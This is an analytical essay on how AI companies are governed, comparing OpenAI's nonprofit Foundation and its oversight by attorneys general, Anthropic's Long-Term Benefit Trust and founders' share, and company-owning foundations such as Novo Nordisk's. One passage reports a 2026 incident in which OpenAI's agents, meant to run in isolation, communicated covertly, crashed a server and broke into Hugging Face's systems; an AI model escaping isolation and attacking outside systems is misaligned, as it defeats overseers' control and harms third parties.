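| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The safety committee and the attorneys general | Critics suspect a breach |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The attorneys general, who get notice of material changes to its authority | The committee had formally requested two delays |
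| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation's board, which has the last word in a dispute | Critics found no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's own board decides who qualifies | Disputed |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general | Met about six weeks before the deadline |
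| The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | The attorneys general and the public | First report not yet out |

Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. His office can bill the Foundation for experts it hires to review a proposed change of control. Anyone who sits on both boards must take annual training in the duties of each. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so the company helps to teach these directors their duties to the Foundation.

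Neither side can end the memorandum alone, but a breach carries no set fine and does not automatically reverse the recapitalisation. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. He could also use his ordinary powers over charities, for example against Foundation directors who tolerated a dangerous release for commercial reasons. His promise not to object to the recapitalisation depended on the accuracy of OpenAI's information, and he reserved all his rights.

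Notice gives an attorney general time to act but no veto. If the Foundation's directors wanted to consent to an amendment that ended their power to appoint the company's board, Bonta's successor would have 21 days to review it and would probably need a court order to stop it. The smallest group that could give the control away is therefore a majority of the Foundation's board, provided that no attorney general sues in time.

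Both states have shown some willingness to act. Jennings, whose office represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries ("all of humanity", in her department's words), said after the deal that she was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta's office is investigating OpenAI, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University, warns that attorneys general have limited capacity and that OpenAI probably received this scrutiny because it is large and visible. A smaller company that drifted from its purpose might never attract their attention.

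A state also has its own interests. California's memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and its billion-dollar contribution to the local economy, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. Bonta may have valued the safety terms just as much, but a company that employs thousands of his voters has some leverage over him. Local interests can also lead an attorney general to go to court, as they did in Pennsylvania when the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company.

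### Two boards with mostly the same members

By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together. It points out that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, and it counts every outside director on the Foundation's board as independent. This defence has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. The outside directors of 2023 complained that Altman had kept them uninformed, and a separate board with no shared members might know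 too little to object in time.

But the overlap weakens the power to remove directors. Suppose the nine shared directors unanimously approved a risky release. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it would need six votes to replace them, and only Kolter and Christiano would not have already approved the release. At least four of the nine would have to vote against their own decision, and perhaps for their own removal. Kolter's committee can stop a release more directly, without replacing anyone.

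*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the deal's first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It treats Christiano's appointment as a response to the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing makes that plausible, but we can't infer from that how he will vote, and someone who joined because of a safety scandal may be more willing to object.

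The report card's evidence about financial interests is stronger. Two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Altman also had about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These interests make it harder to rely on the company's board to decide which of its members are independent, though they do not prove that anyone put their own interests first.

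The rules for dismissing the chief executive have also changed. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. If this report is right, six of the eight eligible directors would now have to agree, and three could block a dismissal. The Foundation could first replace some of the eight, but the delay would give a chief executive time to rally staff and investors, who rallied within a weekend in 2023.

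Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) went further, judging that Altman had brought the nonprofit's board much more tightly under his control, so that it could dismiss him again only in theory. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Castanet that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to, and Kolter has since testified to smaller interventions that worked. The new board has not faced a test comparable to Altman's dismissal.

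Some of the same critics have tried to influence OpenAI through its future shareholders. In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, publicised a letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sold shares to the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and her co-author Orson Aguilar warned investors that the Foundation must put its mission above the share price and would control the board even if it sold its stake.

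This is compatible with the complaint that the Foundation never uses its power, because a board that defers to the company today could be replaced by one that does not, and anyone who buys the shares takes that risk. The letter also gives OpenAI a reason to reassure investors that the Foundation will stay passive, which is the opposite of what most of these critics want.

### Who stopped the models in 2026

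The best evidence that the safety committee can delay a model is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. A guardian had refused something and got its way, which did not happen in 2023. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A two-week delay that the engineers wanted anyway would be weak evidence of the committee's power.

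The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. By May 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cyber evaluations three days later, and within days hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At several points somebody had to decide whether to stop, which is the kind of decision the safety rules cover.

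Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, although the committee's main power is to stop things before they happen.

In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of Astra, its next model, because the model was approaching the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. These decisions cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, so they are better evidence of its caution than any published principle.

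Whether the decisions to pause training are also evidence for the charter depends on who made them. If executives paused the training on their own judgement, they showed restraint, but different executives could have carried on. If the committee ordered a pause and the executives obeyed despite opposing it, the Foundation's power worked under pressure. Not For Private Gain credits the company with the August pause and does not say which of the two happened. The Foundation's power to order a pause is therefore not enough to show that it ordered this one.

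OpenAI's own procedures make a decision by management the likelier explanation for August. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Settling the question would require minutes showing who first proposed each pause and whether Kolter's committee voted before or after the executives had decided.

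### Musk v. OpenAI and the planned share offering

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private person can enforce a charity's purpose when its board and the attorneys general have accepted a change. Attorneys general normally do that enforcement, and the groups behind EyesOnOpenAI have mostly written to officials asking them to act.

As a founder and early donor, Musk could claim that OpenAI had wronged him personally. The Grunin Center recounts that the judge dismissed his claim for breach of contract but let claims of fraud and unjust enrichment proceed toward trial. Such claims are open to someone who gave money and says the recipients deceived him, but not to someone who gave nothing, however badly the charity had strayed.

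In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk dropped a demand for about $100 billion in damages. He instead asked the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company. He also wanted the two men to give the charity the equity and other benefits they had gained from the for-profit business. He said he wanted none of the money himself. Musk owns a rival AI company, so he stood to gain from OpenAI's disruption even if every dollar went to the charity. OpenAI reportedly asked California's attorney general to intervene against him.

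The trial in May did not quickly lead to the changes Musk wanted. On the first anniversary of the recapitalisation, OpenAI Group was still a public benefit corporation controlled by the Foundation, Altman was still its chief executive and a director, and Brockman was still its president.

Meanwhile, OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and the treatment of minors. Ten attorneys general separately asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings. By September, the press expected the offering in 2027 or sooner.

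An offering of new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent but would not change its Class N rights unless the Foundation's board agreed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the safety committee's contract, will survive the listing. Investors could demand weaker rights for the Foundation as a condition of buying. The board would then have to decide whether to refuse, and nine of its 11 members would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

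## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, the company OpenAI's directors considered merging with in November 2023, makes the AI model Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no stake in the profits, can elect most of the board. Before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Anthropic gave its founders a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder business. The trust and the founders therefore both have control over the company, and the founders include executives whom the trust oversees.

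### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that lets shareholders elect directors who care only about profit. The founders created the trust to address that problem. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the example of trustees making sure that the company's leaders have reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

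Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who worked on the trust for Anthropic, give the fullest account of its original design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They set it up as a purpose trust, which holds property for a stated purpose instead of for named people. The trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value. The stock allowed the trustees to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money.

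Anthropic chose the first trustees. After that, the five trustees were to choose their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but neither has a vote. A trustee can therefore stay on over Anthropic's objections if the other trustees support him, but can lose his seat within a year if they don't.

The trustees also have a right to any information they reasonably need from the company, which can refuse in limited cases, such as to protect customers' secrets or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Such rights would have helped OpenAI's outside directors, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

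The rules on who can sue the trustees are less reassuring. In an ordinary private trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founding documents can give the right to sue to someone else, called an enforcer. Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both might want to sue if the trustees held back a profitable product, but they have little reason to if the trustees let a dangerous one through. The lawyers list no enforcer who represents the public, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

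### The stockholders' failsafe

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers even if every trustee objected, and the supermajority required would grow over the years.

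If the threshold were 75 per cent, holders of three-quarters of the votes could strip the trust of its powers the first time it blocked something they badly wanted. They might never need to, because trustees who knew this would hesitate to block anything most investors cared about. The trust's strength depended on the exact threshold and on who held the shares, neither of which was public at first.

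This led a critic at the newsletter AI Lab Watch to ask whether the trust was powerless. The critic obtained the company's founding document from the state of Delaware and published the findings in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The document gave the voting thresholds but not who held how many shares, so the critic kept the original concerns, while counting the lack of bad surprises slightly in the trust's favour. As the critic read it, the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the stock's powers before then, which seemed too good to be true. A weaker clause required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of half the voting power. The critic would have preferred a trigger of 2 per cent.

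In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined a later version of the certificate in October 2026 and also found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. The company's lawyers had described one, so loops reasoned that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could choose.

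Anthropic's lawyers had already defended the failsafe as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. Any guardian whom no outsider can remove poses that danger. The lawyers called the trust a modest experiment and said the threshold would rise as the technology grew more powerful and the need for commitment increased. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he told them it could not.

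Investors had good reason to like that answer, but it does not reassure the critics, who wanted a guardian that could impose a costly decision on unwilling investors. The failsafe exists to let investors undo such a decision. By May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion within a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, so it mattered in practice who held the votes.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. That draft had no founders' share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared the seven drafts. A later draft added the founders' share. The public version of 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out five classes of stock.

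| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9 per cent of the total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
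| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1 per cent of the total | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few listed matters | None |

(OpenAI also has a Class N, but that one lets its nonprofit appoint the board.)

The number of votes carried by the founders' share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1 per cent of the total. If the public and other investors hold 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sells another 5 billion shares, it carries about 15.06 billion. Many founders have lost control of their companies through stock sales, but such sales cannot dilute the voting power of this share.

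The founders' economic interest is much smaller than their voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Public Benefit Fund's 847 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. By that ratio, the founders own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity. They would then own about 2 per cent of the company together and still cast a majority of the votes.

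The two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah decide together how to vote the share. Each of the seven has one vote, so any four can usually decide, though some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says that if no majority forms, the share generally follows the Class A holders. Suppose three founders favoured a merger, three opposed it and one abstained, while the Class A votes split 70 to 30 in favour. The founders' share would also split 70 to 30, and the merger would pass. Dario Amodei therefore needs three allies to control the company. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like, which gives them more than 50.1 per cent whenever they agree.

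Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares. This removes one of the early critics' worries, that the largest corporate investors might vote to abolish the trust. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains on his blog, thezvi. An employee who pledged nothing would have little or no say. The voters with the most Class E shares have therefore given up some of the money they could have made from a higher share price. They still have a reason to care about the price, because their chosen charities would get more if it rose.

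### Who prevails when the trust and the founders disagree

Anthropic's board had seven seats in October 2026. Before the offering, the common shareholders elected two directors, the Amodeis. Investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and the trust elected four. Under the new charter, the trust still elects a majority, and the general vote, which the founders control, decides the rest. On a board of seven, the trust would choose four directors and the founders three. Outside investors can no longer fill a seat by themselves.

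If the trust's four directors vote together, they outvote the founders' three on any board decision, including whether to release a model or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees cannot make either decision themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they wanted Amodei to go and two of their four directors refused, they would have to remove those two, find replacements who agreed, and wait for the new board to vote. The founders' share would not help him, because it has no vote on the trust's directors. But the process would give him time to rally staff and customers, and the trustees would have to find people willing to join a board in order to dismiss a famous chief executive.

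The trust elects four of the seven directors, so a single trust-elected director who sides with the founders gives them a majority. Mowshowitz warns that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed anyone else's consent to fill that seat, it could choose only three directors on its own, the same number as the founders. A refusal could then leave the seat empty and the board split three to three.

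A vacancy had already left the board evenly divided. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left it with three of the six sitting directors. According to loops, the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, if the trust's directors had voted together against the other three on releasing a risky model, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. This was because the trustees were slow to use their existing power to fill the seat.

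Some decisions, such as a merger or a charter amendment, need a shareholder vote as well as board approval, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block them. For example, the trust's directors could refuse to put a sale of Anthropic to a vote even if the founders wanted it, and the founders could vote down a sale that the directors supported.

The most serious disagreement would be over the trust's existence. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the 2023 failsafe has passed from the investors to them. How easily they could use it depends on what share of the employees' votes the founders need. If they need nearly all of them, a sizeable minority of worried employees could protect the trust, but if half is enough, the trust is safe only while the founders lack majority support among employees.

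A coalition of executives and staff also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, though its members had no votes and had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, executives and staff could win by voting. Voting is more orderly and might save a company from being destroyed over a weekend, but it also makes the guardian easier to overrule, since employees would not have to risk their jobs or find another employer with enough computers for all of them.

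### What happens when the founders' share ends

The founders' share has no expiry date. It begins to lapse once the group has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. Until the lapse begins, three of the original seven founders are enough to keep the share in force, and they could do so for decades.

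Once the founders' share ends, the Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and they decide general shareholder questions. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The trust can still elect a majority of the board as long as its Class T share remains in place. The trust may therefore be most secure after the founders have gone, when no insiders have special votes to use against it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks that point will come well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

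It makes sense for the trust to gain strength later if the founders are trustworthy now and their successors may not be. But if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, the trust will face them while its rivals inside the company are strongest.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main activity has been appointing people. In October 2026, the directors it had chosen for Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined in April. (Anthropic did not announce that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination.) All three have experience running large organisations, but none made his name in AI safety. None depends on Anthropic for his career, which should make it easier for them to refuse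 an executive's request.

The trustees have similar backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The company lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, yet Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems fair, though trustees can hire experts, and Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions.

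Appointments show that the trust functions, but not whether it can refuse anything. The closest it has come to a test was in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened a promise that had helped to make its reputation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the development of stronger models to adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. The essay also reports that one critic had heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had himself tied up to hear the sirens safely. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

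No public record shows that the trustees approved, opposed or delayed the change. They may have agreed with it, since a reasonable trustee could accept the argument that a company that stops alone while its rivals continue may give up its influence without making anyone safer. They may also have objected in private and lost, or heard about the change too late to affect it. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so at most three of the directors whom loops identifies as the trust's choices could have been on it. Even if all the trust's appointees had objected, they probably could not have outvoted the other directors.

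The episode is poor evidence that the trust is weak, because outsiders don't know whether it tried to act. It is better evidence of how little the trust has to tell the public. Anthropic changed a promise that employees had compared to Ulysses's ropes, and the trust, which is responsible for the company's purpose, did not have to say whether it had consented. Minutes of the trustees' meetings from that winter would show whether Anthropic consulted them before the decision and whether any voted against it.

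### Protection from investors or power for executives

Anthropic's argument for the founders' share begins with the risk that, after the public offering, funds with no interest in the mission could buy shares and press for faster releases, less spending on safety or a sale to the highest bidder. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together over how to develop AI, have stayed together since, and have promised to give away most of their wealth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts them with Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX alone. The seven founders need a majority to act, so they are less likely to act on one person's whim.

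The trust already kept investors from electing a majority of the board, which weakens this argument. Under the June 2026 draft, a hostile fund could have bought every share on the market and still faced a board that the trust controlled. The founders' share also prevents investors from electing the other directors, from forcing through a charter amendment or a sale with the help of a few sympathetic directors, and from gathering a supermajority of all general votes to change the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the company's warning that the arrangement will make unwelcome mergers and takeover bids more difficult.

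The last of these protections matters most. If a stockholders' failsafe like the one from 2023 had survived the offering, a determined group of investors could eventually have bought enough votes to use it. Because the founders permanently hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, investors cannot reach a supermajority of the general vote without them. If the founders use their veto to defend the trust, the mission is safer than it was. But nothing obliges them to, and on Mowshowitz's reading they also have their own way to overrule the trust.

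The founders are also the people a guardian is most likely to have to restrain. Dario Amodei runs the company, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. If they came to believe that only Anthropic could be trusted with powerful AI, and that any safeguard that slowed it down would therefore endanger the world, they could capture it without being greedy, provided two more founders agreed with them. A pledge to give away 80 per cent of one's shares is good protection against greed but not against overconfidence.

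Outside shareholders do not always side with profit against the public, either. In August 2026 Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise such concerns at annual meetings, and the company had resisted them. A founder with voting control can ignore investors who have noticed a real danger as well as those who want a quick profit.

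Research on share prices cannot settle this dispute, because a company could earn excellent returns for shareholders while abandoning its purpose. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Single-class companies trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may therefore have less to fear from powerful founders than they suppose, although strong companies may also find it easier to impose such terms.

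Anthropic's founders have a better legal defence than some other founders because the company disclosed its terms before it sold shares to the public. Buyers who disliked the terms could stay away or pay less, so they will find it hard to complain later that the founders took something from them. The Legal 500 notes that Cloudflare's founders are in court in Delaware because they tried to add special control seven years after their company went public, when other shareholders already owned their votes.

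Investors also have influence beyond their votes. Amazon and Google have no vote on general matters, but they rent Anthropic the computers it runs on. A Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, including $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, owed whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, which would cover two to three years of these payments if they were spread evenly and it had no revenue. It could therefore afford a pause of some months, which OpenAI's nonprofit could hardly have done in 2023. A long pause would leave it paying for idle computers, which would put pressure even on directors with no ties to investors.

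A government can also pressure the company without holding votes. The blog post *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) even claims that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could, and neither the trust's share nor the founders' could have prevented that.

The founders' share probably shifts more risk than it removes. Investors lost some real ways to attack the mission, but the trust had already denied them the most important one. The executives gained a majority in the general vote, control of the remaining board seats and, if Mowshowitz is right, a way to overrule the trust with the help of their own staff. The founders' record makes this less alarming than it would be at most companies. A different judgement would be reasonable if Class E needed an overwhelming majority to act against the trust, or if the trustees had already refused the founders something important in private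 and prevailed. The trust has the votes to oppose the founders on the board if it fills its seats and its directors vote together, but there is no public case of it opposing them.

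## Foundations that own companies: Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Hershey

An industrial foundation holds a controlling stake in a business but has no owners itself, so nobody can buy or inherit it. A founder gives it shares and writes down its purposes, and its own board runs it from then on. Anthropic's trust holds one share with no economic rights, whereas an industrial foundation usually owns a large part of the company and gives away the dividends. Some of these foundations are about a century old, so they have been through more disputes than the guardian of any AI company.

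Danish law calls foundations that own companies enterprise foundations. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*, they are supervised by the Danish Business Authority, a government agency. In Germany, the federal state where a foundation has its seat supervises it, and the tax office checks that a charitable foundation spends its money on charity. In the United States, a state's attorney general is the supervisor, as with OpenAI's nonprofit.

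### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its majority

The Novo Nordisk Foundation dates from the 1920s, when the Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained the right to make insulin in Scandinavia. It wholly owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, through which it now controls Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, and Novonesis, which makes enzymes. The foundation's charitable purposes are medical research, diabetes hospitals and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

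Novo Nordisk's A shares carry ten votes each and its B shares carry one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The A shares make up about 24 per cent of the capital, so they carry about 76 per cent of the votes. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares and some B shares, which together gave it 28.1 per cent of the capital and 77.3 per cent of the votes at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Results 2025*. Someone who bought every other share would own nearly 72 per cent of the company but could not outvote Novo Holdings in an election of directors.

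The Foundation can't easily give up this position. The A shares do not trade on any exchange, and the Foundation's articles forbid selling them, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The articles, published by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, allow it to give up control only in connection with events such as a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if the Danish foundation authority consents. The authority can block such a change by withholding consent, whereas the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI would have to go to court.

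The Foundation can elect Novo Nordisk's directors on its own, but other shareholders can stop it from changing the company's articles. Electing directors takes a simple majority, while Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains that changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every share were represented, the Foundation would need the support of holders of another 39 per cent of the capital to change the articles.

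The Foundation's board has ten members, three of whom represent employees of the two companies. The other seven hold their seats under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*. Members of this group nominate any newcomer to it, and the board must approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority. No public authority can appoint a member under this procedure. The seven serve one-year terms and must retire at 75. The board's guideline limits service to 12 years, though Steen Riisgaard joined in March 2013 and had a term running to May 2026.

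### How the Foundation replaced most of the company's board

Novo Nordisk pioneered the new weight-loss drugs and was briefly the most valuable company in Europe. Then its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it, and pharmacies in the United States sold cheap copies of Wegovy while the original was scarce. By October 2025, Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 56 per cent in a year.

The Foundation acted in stages. On 16 May 2025, after talks between the leaders of the Foundation's and the company's boards, Novo Nordisk's directors announced that they would replace the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer. The Foundation wanted to be closer to the board's discussions, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Maziar Mike Doustdar, an insider, became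 chief executive in August and announced in September that he would cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs.

The two boards then disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. The company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping the rest for continuity. The Foundation wanted a much larger change and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March. In the company's 21 October announcement (Novo Nordisk, 2025), Lund wrote that the two sides had been unable to reach "a common understanding" and that the directors had considered the Foundation's majority of the votes before calling a special meeting of shareholders. Seven of the 12 directors would not stand again: Lund, his deputy Henrik Poulsen and the five other independent members. The five who stayed were the chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees.

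Sørensen was blunter. He told analysts that the disagreement was about "speed and scope" and that the old board had been slow to see how the American market was changing (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The company had also hired far too many people, and he called the result "a huge failure". That criticism applies in part to the Foundation, which Sørensen had chaired since 2018. With more than 70 per cent of the votes, it could have replaced any of those directors years earlier.

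The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates the same day, with Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong, who chaired Novonesis, as his deputy. One nominee, a former head of research at Pfizer, withdrew for personal reasons on the eve of the vote. Shareholders elected the other four on 14 November. According to the resolutions Novo Nordisk (2025) published, Sørensen promised the meeting that he would look after the interests of all shareholders.

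Some of those shareholders were uneasy. A trader at one investor in the company said he couldn't recall such a large shake-up in nearly 20 years. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* recounts that a reporter on the analysts' call asked whether the Foundation's power might scare off other investors, and Sørensen replied that he hoped not. Norway's state investment fund, which held 1.6 per cent, abstained on Sørensen's election. Before the March 2026 meeting, it announced that it would abstain again because of concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*. The meeting still re-elected him and added three directors, including Jan van de Winkel, who runs the biotechnology company Genmab.

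The Foundation also broke its own governance principles by having Sørensen chair both the Foundation and Novo Nordisk, as it admits in its annual report. Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings and says he will stay at Novo Nordisk for no more than two or three years, until the company has recovered and he has found a successor, but nobody outside the Foundation can hold him to that. After the November vote, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders counted as independent, which the company planned to correct in March.

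### Why the Foundation prevailed

OpenAI's nonprofit had lost a similar contest in 2023 within five days. The two had comparable legal powers, so other differences must explain most of the contrast. The Novo directors who left were part-time overseers, and the laboratories and factories ran without them. The Foundation had replacements ready on the day of the announcement. It also publicly backed the new chief executive and his plan, so he had no reason to fear the change. Novo's shares fell 2.4 per cent that day, which suggests that investors disliked the news but did not panic.

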